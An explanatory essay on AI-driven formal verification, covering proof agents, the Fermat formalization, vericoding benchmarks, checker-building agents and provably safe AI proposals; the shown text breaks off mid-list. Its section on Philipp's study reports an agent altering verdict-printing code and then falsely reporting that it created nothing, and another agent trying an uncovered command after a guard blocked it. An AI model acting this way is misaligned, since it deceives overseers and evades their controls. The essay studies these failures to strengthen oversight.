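Necula and Lee's prover could handle four short packet filters, but a person had to step in when a program contained a loop. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, say that developers formally verify only a tiny fraction of software because verification takes much more human labour than programming. Even experts find the work slow and error-prone, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a practitioner's account of trying Claude Code when it was new. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding *agent*, an AI model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. To the practitioner's surprise, it completed many complex proof steps by itself, though it still needed a human "project manager".

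Bursuc and colleagues expect AI to remove most of this labour. They imagine that compilers will verify every program as a final step and that people will write only specifications. The models don't have to be reliable for this. If each independent attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, a model needs ten attempts on average, and a sound checker accepts only a correct one. Unreliability therefore adds time and expense but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

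### The generate-and-check loop

Bursuc and colleagues used a simple version of the loop that most such systems share:

1. A script gives the model a file that contains the specification, with gaps where the program and its proof should go.
2. The model writes text for the gaps, and the script inserts it. The specification lies outside the gaps.
3. A filter looks for known ways to skip a proof, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet.
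4. The checker runs on the completed file.
5. If the filter and the checker both accept the file, the task counts as solved. Otherwise the script sends the error messages back to the model and asks for a corrected version.

The model had five attempts at most tasks and ten at the hardest group.

One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so [1, 0, 1] has the value 1 + 4 = 5. The specification requires the program to return, for any two such lists, a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of their values.

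Suppose the model writes a program that adds digit by digit but forgets the last carry. For 3 and 5, the program returns [0, 0, 0], which is 0, instead of [0, 0, 0, 1], which is 8. The model also tries to prove the program correct by induction on the length of the lists. The proof gets stuck in the case where the digits have run out and the carry is still 1, and Lean's error message shows the equation left to prove. The model can then add the missing digit and try again. If the program had been right and only the proof wrong, the model could have kept the program and repaired the proof.

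General-purpose models now do well in such loops without special training in proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks in one set, compared with published results of 94, 69 and 65 for three other systems.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to close. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalize a proof in Lean. Its first phase has funding until 2029 and assumes some deep results from the 1980s without proving them.

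In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote the one-line statement of the goal, occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and wrote no other mathematics or Lean code. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, so their contribution was the formalization. They also built on Mathlib, Lean's community library of formal mathematics, and adapted some files from Buzzard's project and one other.

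Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia researchers had designed for formalizing mathematics. It keeps a graph in which each theorem statement points to the ones its proof uses. An agent can prove a statement from others that are still unproved, so dozens of agents could work on different levels of the argument at once. The platform marks a theorem as proved once every statement its proof depends on, directly or indirectly, has a proof. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helped the agents find and reuse earlier results.

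Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. A false statement could not have made the final theorem wrong, because it would have no valid proof, but the agents could have wasted days on it and on everything that depended on it. On the last day, one agent argued through a case and approved a false lemma, and another computed the same case and found a counterexample. The agents' time estimates were as unreliable as people's often are. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes.

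The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. Anthropic puts the agents' output at about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce.

### What the rechecks added

Prove2Me's "proved" mark did not settle the matter, because the platform checks each proof separately and takes the statements it depends on as given. If one theorem's proof relied on a second theorem, and the second theorem's proof relied on the first, both proofs could pass although neither theorem had been established. The team therefore checked the collection as a whole:

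- The morning after the run, they recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
- The next day, they built everything as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on any `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. It also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.
- A tool called comparator confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference file that used only Mathlib, and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.
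- A second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers had written in Rust, also accepted every declaration. The team had modified it slightly to make it faster, without changing its rules.

The second kernel is the kind of independent check that the de Bruijn criterion calls for. Checking the list of axioms can also expose a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows one, a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept because of a bug outside the kernel, but its list of axioms includes an extra one.

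Someone who wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true can therefore skip the 13 million lines. They have to read the final statement, know what Mathlib means by whole numbers and powers, and trust the kernels and the tools around them. Unusual intermediate definitions wouldn't affect the result, because the final statement doesn't mention them.

Someone who wants to reuse the intermediate results has much more to read. Buzzard concluded from the proof that AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon". Claude's assessment, which Anthropic reproduces, was more cautious. The theorems with famous names are restricted versions, strong enough for this argument but not for general use. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of another. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19 per cent of the proof files needed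 individual repair.

Other systems are also formalizing advanced mathematics. Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, ranks first on Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If a manuscript's main result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can check that result by running the checker and comparing the formal statement with the claim in the text. Otherwise, someone has to referee the whole argument, and AI models can now write such arguments much faster than mathematicians can read them.

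### Vericoding

Bursuc and colleagues introduced the word *vericoding* for having an AI model write a program and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from an informal description, without a proof. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications. In 2025, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27 per cent in Lean.

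Dafny and Verus translate a program and its specification into verification conditions, which they pass to an automatic solver, so the model only has to add hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model has to write much more of the proof. This probably explains part of the difference between the success rates, but the three sets also contained different tasks.

The rates have risen quickly. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a search tool for Mathlib and up to 50 calls per task. The model solved 95.0 per cent of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. These tasks are only a small selection from the Lean set, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 27 per cent.

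An older Dafny test has a longer record of results, but it sets the easier task of restoring the hints in an existing program. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) reported a best rate of 68 per cent. Bursuc and colleagues reported 96 per cent a year later. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), however, the 96 per cent counts every program that at least one of several models solved, and the best single model reached about 89 per cent. *AxDafny* (2026) then reached 92.7 per cent with a single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

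The most complete result so far concerns VeriContest, a collection of 1,007 programming-competition problems in Rust. In the original evaluation, GPT-5.5 received a program and its specification, and produced a valid Verus proof on the first attempt for 13.95 per cent of the problems. A few months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the whole collection into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, or $1.35 per proof.

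One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program keeps the digits it has not yet used in one variable and the result so far in another. Starting from 123, the pair changes as follows:

> (123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

The proof needs a loop invariant. The agent's invariant is that F(c, r) always equals the expected answer, where F(c, r) is the number obtained by moving the remaining digits of c, last digit first, onto the end of r. This holds at the start, where F(123, 0) = 321, and each pass preserves it because the loop moves one digit as F does. When no digits remain, F(0, r) is r, so the program returns the expected answer. The full specification also covers negative numbers and results too large to store. Opus 5.5 found this invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes, without seeing the benchmark's own proof, which uses essentially the same idea.

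The jump from 13.95 to 100 per cent has several causes. Serbanuta and colleagues used a newer model, worked in Lean, and allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem, although 71 per cent of the proofs passed on the first check. The model seems to matter most. When they tried Opus 5.5 with Verus under the benchmark's own rules, it solved all but one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The task was also narrower than vericoding, since the agents received finished programs and only had to prove them correct.

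The result also depends on components that Lean does not check. Its kernel checks proofs about a translation of the program, while the computer runs the original Rust. Serbanuta and colleagues, who developed the verifier they were testing, compared the two versions on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems and found no disagreement. They also had to restate every specification. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the restated specifications, and AI agents reviewed the rest, in some cases only by sampling. These checks are good evidence, but formal proof is supposed to replace tests and reviews like these.

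Because nobody has to trust the producer, a cheaper one can do much of the work. In a second run, Serbanuta and colleagues had OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna try every theorem first, then gave Opus 5.5 the ones Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus the other 179, at a recorded cost of $643. Both models' proofs had to pass the same check, so those from the weaker model were just as trustworthy.

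A verified program can still fail if its specification leaves something out. *AxDafny* produced 52 verified programs for medium-difficulty competition problems. After translation into Python, only 6 passed the original tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The proofs covered only what the specifications required, as with the packet filter that selected the wrong packets.

### Agents that build the checkers

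The agents in the Fermat and VeriContest projects wrote proofs for checkers that already existed. In his November 2026 study, Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had agents build the checkers as well.

He began with a weakness in verifiers such as Verus. Verus sends formulas to z3 rather than checking proofs itself. z3 is an *SMT solver*, which resembles a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic and other kinds of data. Verus accepts a program if z3 finds every formula unsatisfiable. Its verdict therefore depends on a large solver in which researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs. Agents rewarded for passing the verifier might learn to exploit such bugs.

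Philipp's solution was to accept a solver's answer only with a certificate that a verified checker had approved. AI agents, almost all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every definition, proof and line of code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, and nobody reviewed the generated code or proofs. For each type of certificate, the work went as follows:

1. Agents wrote a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle. It defined what the solver's claim means and how to check a certificate for it.
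2. The person reviewed the specification for its intent, while other agents searched for counterexamples. The specification was then frozen: software blocked attempts by the implementing agents to edit it. An agent that found it unworkable could report the problem but not change the text.
3. Agents proved in Isabelle that the checking method was sound, and Isabelle generated a slow *reference checker* from the definitions.
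4. Separate agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.

When both checkers are run, a false certificate has to get past both. The checkers use different code, proofs and compilers, but they are not fully independent. The second group of agents read the first group's definitions, and nearly all the agents used the same model, so they could have made the same mistakes. Reviews and tests support the claim that the Rust copy of the specification matches the original, but there is no proof. Formulas about the fixed-length numbers inside a processor had only one checker.

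The agents also modified z3 to write certificates. For example, suppose a formula requires that a = b, that p is true of a, and that p is false of b. The certificate includes the step that if a and b are equal, p must be true of both or of neither. The contradiction then follows by unit propagation, with hints as in the LRAT format.

This allowed Philipp to deal with a circularity in his design. The fast checkers relied on Verus, which relied on z3, the solver he wanted to stop trusting. He collected all 3,726 formulas that Verus had sent to z3 while verifying the three fast checkers and 17 example programs. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and the separate checker for fixed-length numbers accepted the other 16. Another program confirmed that each formula matched the corresponding condition in Verus's intermediate language. The whole process took about as long as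 the original verification. Philipp cautions that he or his agents wrote the example programs, so the 100% acceptance rate shows only that the certificates cover the code they were designed for.

He tested a second kind of solver on a wider range of problems. In *answer-set programming*, a user writes rules, and the solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them without circular support. Security researchers use it to search for attacks on communication protocols, where "no answer set" means that no attack exists within the limits of the search. The solver can also look for the best set of countermeasures. As with SAT solvers, a claim that no answer exists, or that no better one exists, needs a proof. The solver clingo wrote proofs in 15,693 runs, and both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of them.

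### What stayed trusted, and what leaked

Philipp publishes a list of everything that still has to be correct. The main items are:

- the specifications, at 2,546 lines of Isabelle and 2,538 lines in the Rust copies;
- Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and several compilers;
- the part of Verus that translates Rust into its intermediate language;
- the code that reads input files and prints verdicts;
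- the tools that protect the specifications and search for skipped proofs.

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and the person had to review about 5,000 lines of specifications instead of the whole system. The trusted base is still much larger than the 2,700 lines of Appel's group. It includes about 8,500 lines of input, driver and output code that no person has read, and Philipp relies on tests and second implementations to find errors in that code.

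The new checkers exposed soundness defects in widely used tools. Three existing proof checkers accepted false proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One of them, DRAT-trim, misread certain numbers and found a contradiction where there was none. Four solvers, including z3 and clingo's solving component clasp, wrongly reported that some problems had no solution, and clasp also reported a wrong optimum. A fifth solver, Sundance, sometimes produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given. Necula and Lee's consumer guards against that error by computing the formula on its own. Philipp reported the unfixed defects to the maintainers of the tools still in use, and several were fixed within three days.

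He also tested his own safeguards. He first asked agents to attack the system, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so he used a fixed set of planted defects instead. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and the program that compared formulas with their intended meaning caught every mismatch. But 14 of the 61 planted defects got past the automatic checks, all through the ordinary software that policed the agents. That software did not block every way of editing a frozen specification, missed some skipped proofs, and counted tests that tested nothing as passes. The code that printed the verdict could also be altered to report success for a rejected proof.

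After repairs, the system stopped all the planted defects. Philipp notes that this is little evidence that it would stop other attacks, because he wrote the repairs with those defects in mind. The protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable them.

Two incidents suggest why he counts only evidence that the agents cannot influence. In the first, an attacking agent in the first red-team exercise changed the code that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. In the second incident, a guard blocked a command from an agent with a legitimate clean-up task, and the agent tried another command that the guard did not cover. A separate permission system blocked that command.

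## The view that only proof can make superhuman AI safe

Philipp gave no weight to evidence that his agents could influence. The same caution underlies a far more ambitious proposal for AI systems more intelligent than any person. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want powerful machines to run only software that carries a proof of its own safety. In their subtitle, they call the plan "the only path to controllable AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work.

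### Six premises and two conclusions

Their argument has roughly six premises:

1. AI systems will surpass the best people at breaking into computers, deceiving and persuading. Some of these systems will be hostile or have hostile users.
2. Such a system can find weaknesses that testers missed and can manipulate the people who judge it. Training makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't rule it out.
3. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a falsehood in a sound formal system or do what is provably impossible.
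4. A small program can check a proof, whoever wrote it. For the formal language Metamath, 300 lines of Python are enough.
5. AI systems will soon find proofs that people could not.
6. Engineers can build machines that take a dangerous action only after checking a proof that it is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people should write the safety requirements, AI systems should find the proofs, and simple, trusted checkers should determine what may run. Premise 5 was a forecast in 2023, and the Fermat and VeriContest proofs have since confirmed much of it.

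If the argument works, it shows that proof is enough. The subtitle also claims that nothing else is enough, which needs a separate argument. Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem and the fact that a computer has finitely many states. A safety property either holds in every state the computer can reach or fails in at least one. If it holds in all of them, listing the states and checking each one is a proof. So if no proof exists, some course of events violates the property, and a hostile AGI may find it.

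This is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but the absence of a known proof shows much less. Barendregt's array of 289 switches had more settings than the universe has particles, so the list may be far too long to write down, and a shorter proof may be very hard to find. So a system can be safe even if no one can prove it. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who is sympathetic to the plan, adds that the property may be stricter than people need. In that case, even a real violation might do no harm.

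The paper's abstract makes a more defensible claim, that proof is the only path that *guarantees* safety. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a world with AGI might turn out to be safe, but they argue that people could not be sure of this without proof, because a clever adversary can fake every other kind of evidence. Whether society should insist on a guarantee then depends on how much risk it should accept, and Tegmark has allowed for some. In the December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics. But the law he proposed would ban AGI that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least", much as drug regulators require figures for side effects.

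### Requirements from chips to institutions

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with proof-carrying code, which they would extend from memory safety to any requirement that people can state formally. Code with a proof is of little use if its owner can run other code instead, so they add *provably compliant hardware*. This hardware implements *provable contracts*, rules that make it check certain conditions before it acts. A compliant processor, for example, would run only programs that come with a valid proof that they meet its specification. They compare this to a law of physics because the device cannot do what is forbidden, so compliance doesn't depend on the threat of punishment.

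A *provable meta-contract* limits how people may create or change other contracts, for instance by requiring a particular voting procedure. The highest-level meta-contracts might express basic human values that every contract must satisfy.

Tegmark and Omohundro show how the parts fit together with a scenario in which terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it, release it from drones and publicise the attack with automated accounts. Their plan would put a barrier at every stage:

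- Chip factories sell only processors with built-in safety checks.
- Data centres run only AI programs that have a safety certificate.
- Design programs produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for people.
- DNA synthesis machines work only when they receive a proof of safety.
- Drones take off only with a proof of safety.
- Accounts on social media need "proof of humanness".

The attackers would have to get past all of these barriers, but not all of them rest on mathematical proof. A provable contract may also accept a digital signature, which requires trust in the signer. No one can derive from axioms that an account belongs to a human being, so some institution has to issue a credential, and the barrier is only as reliable as that institution.

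Other contracts would limit AI systems without proving anything about their behaviour. For example, a processor could need a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire to keep running, so a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the processors that run AGI, the factories that make them, and their supply chains.

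### Replacing the network with code

Some researchers had already doubted that such proofs were possible for an AGI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected the only provably safe AGI designs to be fictitious ones that need an infeasible amount of computation. Neural networks make such proofs harder because they store what they have learned in billions of numbers with no obvious structure. Existing tools have trouble even with small networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) cites findings that software verifiers struggle with neural-network code and sometimes give wrong answers about it.

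Tegmark and Omohundro agree that language models look too messy for formal verification. They propose, "controversially" by their own description, that powerful deployed systems should generally not be neural networks. Engineers would train a network, extract what it has learned into ordinary code, prove that the code meets its specification, and run the code instead of the network.

They expect little loss of performance, because they think the main strength of neural networks is learning. A network's output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so a training program can calculate which small adjustments will reduce the error. This doesn't work for ordinary code, where changing one symbol usually breaks the program. Searching for good code is also hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. But once training has found a good algorithm, conventional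 software may run it just as efficiently.

There are two ways to get the code. An AI system can write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down a law of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI may be able to do this well, which some researchers think would be too late. Or a second AI system can examine the trained network and work out its algorithm. This would automate *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their answers.

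### An adder recovered from a network

*Opening the AI black box* (2024), by Michaud, Liao and colleagues including Tegmark, automated the second method for small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state. The system, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and simplifies its parameters. It then groups the hidden states into clusters and writes tables showing how each input moves the network from one cluster to another. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python program.

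For binary addition, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which is the number needed to store two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of matching clusters to pairs of bits and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry. In the extracted program, the output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. With the lowest digit first, the program adds 3 and 5 as follows:

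| Digit of 3 | Digit of 5 | Old carry | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is [0, 0, 0, 1], or 8. Michaud and colleagues then proved in Dafny that the method is correct for all binary numbers, including those outside the test set. They had to do this last step by hand.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 Turbo failed when it saw only examples. The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. In some, noise put a few wrong entries in the tables, so no simple formula fitted them. In others, the network stored information in continuous variables, which do not form clusters.

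The proof about the adder concerns the Python program extracted from the network, and nobody had to show that the program behaves like the network. Addition has an exact definition, so the proof would have failed if the extraction had been bad. For a task like translating a novel, there is no exact definition to check the extracted code against. Engineers could compare the code with the network, but they don't trust the network's behaviour. Networks are most useful for tasks like translation, where nobody knows how to write the code and often nobody knows how to write the specification either.

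### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Later work turned to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer for easy extraction. Some of its parts can only fetch a number from another position, and others can only do arithmetic on a few numbers. Training gradually restricts each part to particular inputs. They recovered the formula x + y − 2xy from a network that computes whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and the formula is correct for all four combinations of the two bits.

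Their extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and also handled five tasks that MIPS could not attempt because they involved continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. But their program for binary addition was 99 per cent accurate, whereas MIPS had reached 100 per cent. The difference is negligible for many purposes, but a program that gets even one sum wrong cannot be proved to add correctly.

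In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers of a standard design into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and then removed the parts that made little difference. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs, so these programs are better as explanations than as replacements. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, though parts of it might.

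In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver to verify how a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The result covers 1,280 fixed prompts. To get it, Somani had to remove some of the network's components, replace others with small programs, and adjust the connections to those programs, so the solver verified a modified network rather than the original. The method did not work on a similar task with brackets, because the network's choices were exactly right only when all 144 of its *attention heads*, the parts that move information between positions, remained in place.

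*BlockCert* (2025) borrows more directly from Necula and Lee. It gives each extracted part of a transformer a certificate that a small program can check. The certificate records how closely the extracted part matches the original on a particular dataset, so it doesn't cover other inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that prove something about a network's workings are hard to scale, so they still apply only to small models.

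Extraction has therefore advanced much more slowly than proof search. Vericoding, which Bursuc and colleagues tested, currently looks like the more practical way to carry out the plan, at least where somebody can write the specification.

### Will smarter networks be easier to extract?

Tegmark expects the problem to ease as AI improves. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he conjectured that a more intelligent network can turn a larger fraction of its knowledge into code. He observed that cats cannot write programs, while people can express a modest part of what they know in Python. If a brilliant researcher found a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, engineers would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him at the controls.

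The comparison between cats and people is weak evidence for a trend that is supposed to continue to superintelligence. People who program well still cannot write down how they recognise a face. The amount of unextracted knowledge could also grow even as the extractable share rises. If a network comes to know ten times as much and the extractable share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the remainder is more than six times as large as before.

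Huang and colleagues found some support for a related idea. They trained networks on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. On 11 algorithmic tasks, extraction succeeded for the 8 where at least one network handled the longer inputs and failed for the other 3. On a second set of tasks, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and for none of the 3 that didn't. Networks that have learned a general rule may well be easier to turn into code. But these were small networks on simple tasks, so we cannot infer from them what happens as intelligence grows.

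Much of a language model's knowledge may not need extracting as an algorithm. Tegmark suggested in 2023 that most of the model's parameters store facts, which engineers could move to a database, leaving a smaller part to verify. A proof could then cover how the program uses the database, although it could not show that the facts are true.

### What soundness does not supply

Premise 3 is the strongest part of the argument. For the DNA synthesis machine, let Safe(s) be the formal requirement that a sequence s must meet. If the checker is sound, it will reject every sequence that violates Safe(s), however intelligent the system that produced it. But the plan is meant to stop anyone from using such machines to make a dangerous virus, and that requires several further premises.

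Proof checking also depends on hardware. The machine must run the genuine checker, act on its result and make the same sequence that it checked. An attacker who can rewire the machine can bypass the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, but they list provable tamper detection and reliable sensors among the problems still to solve. A proof that the hardware works would also apply only if the mathematical description matched the physical device. Software proofs have a similar limit. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) points out that a proof about a program relies on assumptions about its environment, including the libraries it calls and the outside data it reads.

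The specification has to be right as well. If Safe(s) considers each order separately, it may miss a danger that arises only from several orders combined. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specifications with help from AI, starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

The plan also requires every relevant machine to follow the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards and compare them to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce them automatically. But processors already in use contain no such checks, and a government or company could build more without them. Bayesian Investor gave the plan about a 50 per cent chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world agreed to require it, but found it hard to see how the world would agree.

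Bayesian Investor also noticed a conflict within the plan. Engineers have to train a powerful network before they can extract anything from it, and training means running the network, which has no safety proof, on processors that are supposed to reject unproven software. One solution is to permit training if there is a proof that nothing can leave the training run except through the process that extracts and verifies the code. The developers would then have to work under the same restriction, so they could not freely experiment with the network to find out why a proof failed.

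## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted engineers to replace neural networks with code that a proof can cover. In 2024 they joined fifteen other researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader proposal that can leave the network as it is. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask developers for a guarantee about the effects of an AI system's actions, with a number attached and evidence that outsiders can audit. The approaches that they call *guaranteed safe AI* have three components:

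- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how engineers build the AI system. It can remain an opaque network, as long as the verifier can establish what its decisions will lead to. They also accept extracting code from the network, as described in the previous section. But a readable model of a domain may be easier to obtain than a readable version of a system that acts skilfully in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They regard which is easier as an empirical question whose answer may differ between domains.

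### From memory accesses to effects

Proof-carrying code already had simple versions of these components. Necula and Lee's description of the Alpha processor served as the world model, and their safety policy stated which memory addresses a program could use. Both dealt only with what happened inside the computer. If a program controls a power grid, however, a specification of only the program's inputs and outputs cannot rule out a blackout. The consumer also needs a model of how each command affects the grid.

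The consequences are also uncertain, so the guarantee is often a limit on a probability:

> Under world model W, policy p violates specification S with probability at most e.

A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action, or gives probabilities for several actions, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. In the packet-filter example, e was zero.

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainty comes without probabilities, and economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. For example, engineers may know how often a generator fails but have no reliable probabilities for what a person will do. The bound has to hold for every distribution in the set, so the proof must cover the worst case that the model allows. Dalrymple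 and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, with a model that lists what people might do without predicting which they will do.

### A plan for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes using this approach to balance power grids, among other uses. Supply has to match demand at every moment, which becomes harder as grids add storage and renewables.

Suppose that an AI system plans which generators to run for the next five minutes. Generators can reduce their output, so the specification only has to rule out a shortage. The consumer will accept a plan if the probability of a shortage is at most one in a million. The world model is as follows:

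- Demand will be between 900 and 1,000 megawatts. The model gives no probabilities within this range.
- Each running generator can supply up to 400 megawatts. It fails during the five minutes with probability at most one in a thousand, independently of the others.
- A charged battery can supply up to 200 megawatts throughout and does not fail.

The AI system first proposes three generators and the battery, with this proof:

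1. Demand is at most 1,000 megawatts.
2. If one generator fails, the other two and the battery can supply 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 megawatts. So a shortage requires at least two failures.
3. For any given pair of generators, the probability that both fail is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.
4. There are three pairs, so the probability of a shortage is at most three in a million.

The proof is valid, but its bound is too high, so the consumer rejects the plan. The AI system then adds a fourth generator, so a shortage now requires three failures. There are four possible groups of three generators, and the probability that all three in a given group fail is at most one in a billion. The new bound is therefore four in a billion, and the consumer accepts the revised plan.

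Someone still has to make sure that the model is right. If it ignores the chance that a storm disables several generators at once, the checker will still accept step 3, although the real risk is higher. The producer must not make the final decision about the model, for the reason Appel's group gave for letting the consumer set the axioms. An AI system that could edit the model could set the failure rate to zero. Dalrymple expects AI tools to help draft world models, but requires teams of people to audit the models.

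### Ten thousand decisions

A grid needs a new plan every few minutes, and the risks accumulate. If each of 10,000 decisions leads to a violation with probability at most one in a million, the probability of at least one violation is at most

> 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100, or 1 per cent.

This holds even if the violations are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the violations were independent and each had a probability of exactly one in a million, the probability of at least one would be 0.995 per cent, so the sum is only a slight overestimate.

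At one decision every five minutes, 10,000 decisions take about five weeks. A year has 105,120 decisions, which raises the bound to about 10.5 per cent. To keep the annual risk below 1 per cent, the consumer would have to lower the limit for each decision to just under one in ten million. After a million decisions at the original limit, the bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer provides any guarantee.

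Each certificate also has to start from the actual situation, since a plan that relies on a charged battery is no use if the previous plan drained it. Dalrymple therefore wants certificates of the form "if condition A holds at the start, the probability of B at a later time lies within this range". Condition A serves the same purpose as the precondition in proof-carrying code. The sum includes only the failures that the specification covers. If each decision slightly overheats a transformer that eventually burns out, a specification about five-minute shortages won't cover the damage.

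The model itself may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a policy always meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 10,000 steps, this is 99 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand. Even a flawless proof can therefore leave a large risk, and ε has to come from evidence about the world.

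### Certificates for a whole run

Some certificates don't require adding up the risk of every step. Suppose operators measure the shortfall in a power reserve on a scale from 0 to 100. At 0 the reserve is full and the emergency is over, and at 100 there is a blackout. In between, the shortfall rises or falls by 1 each minute with equal probability.

The certificate is a function that assigns the number V(k) = k/100 to a shortfall of k. The checker confirms three facts about it:

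- V is never negative.
- V is 1 at the blackout.
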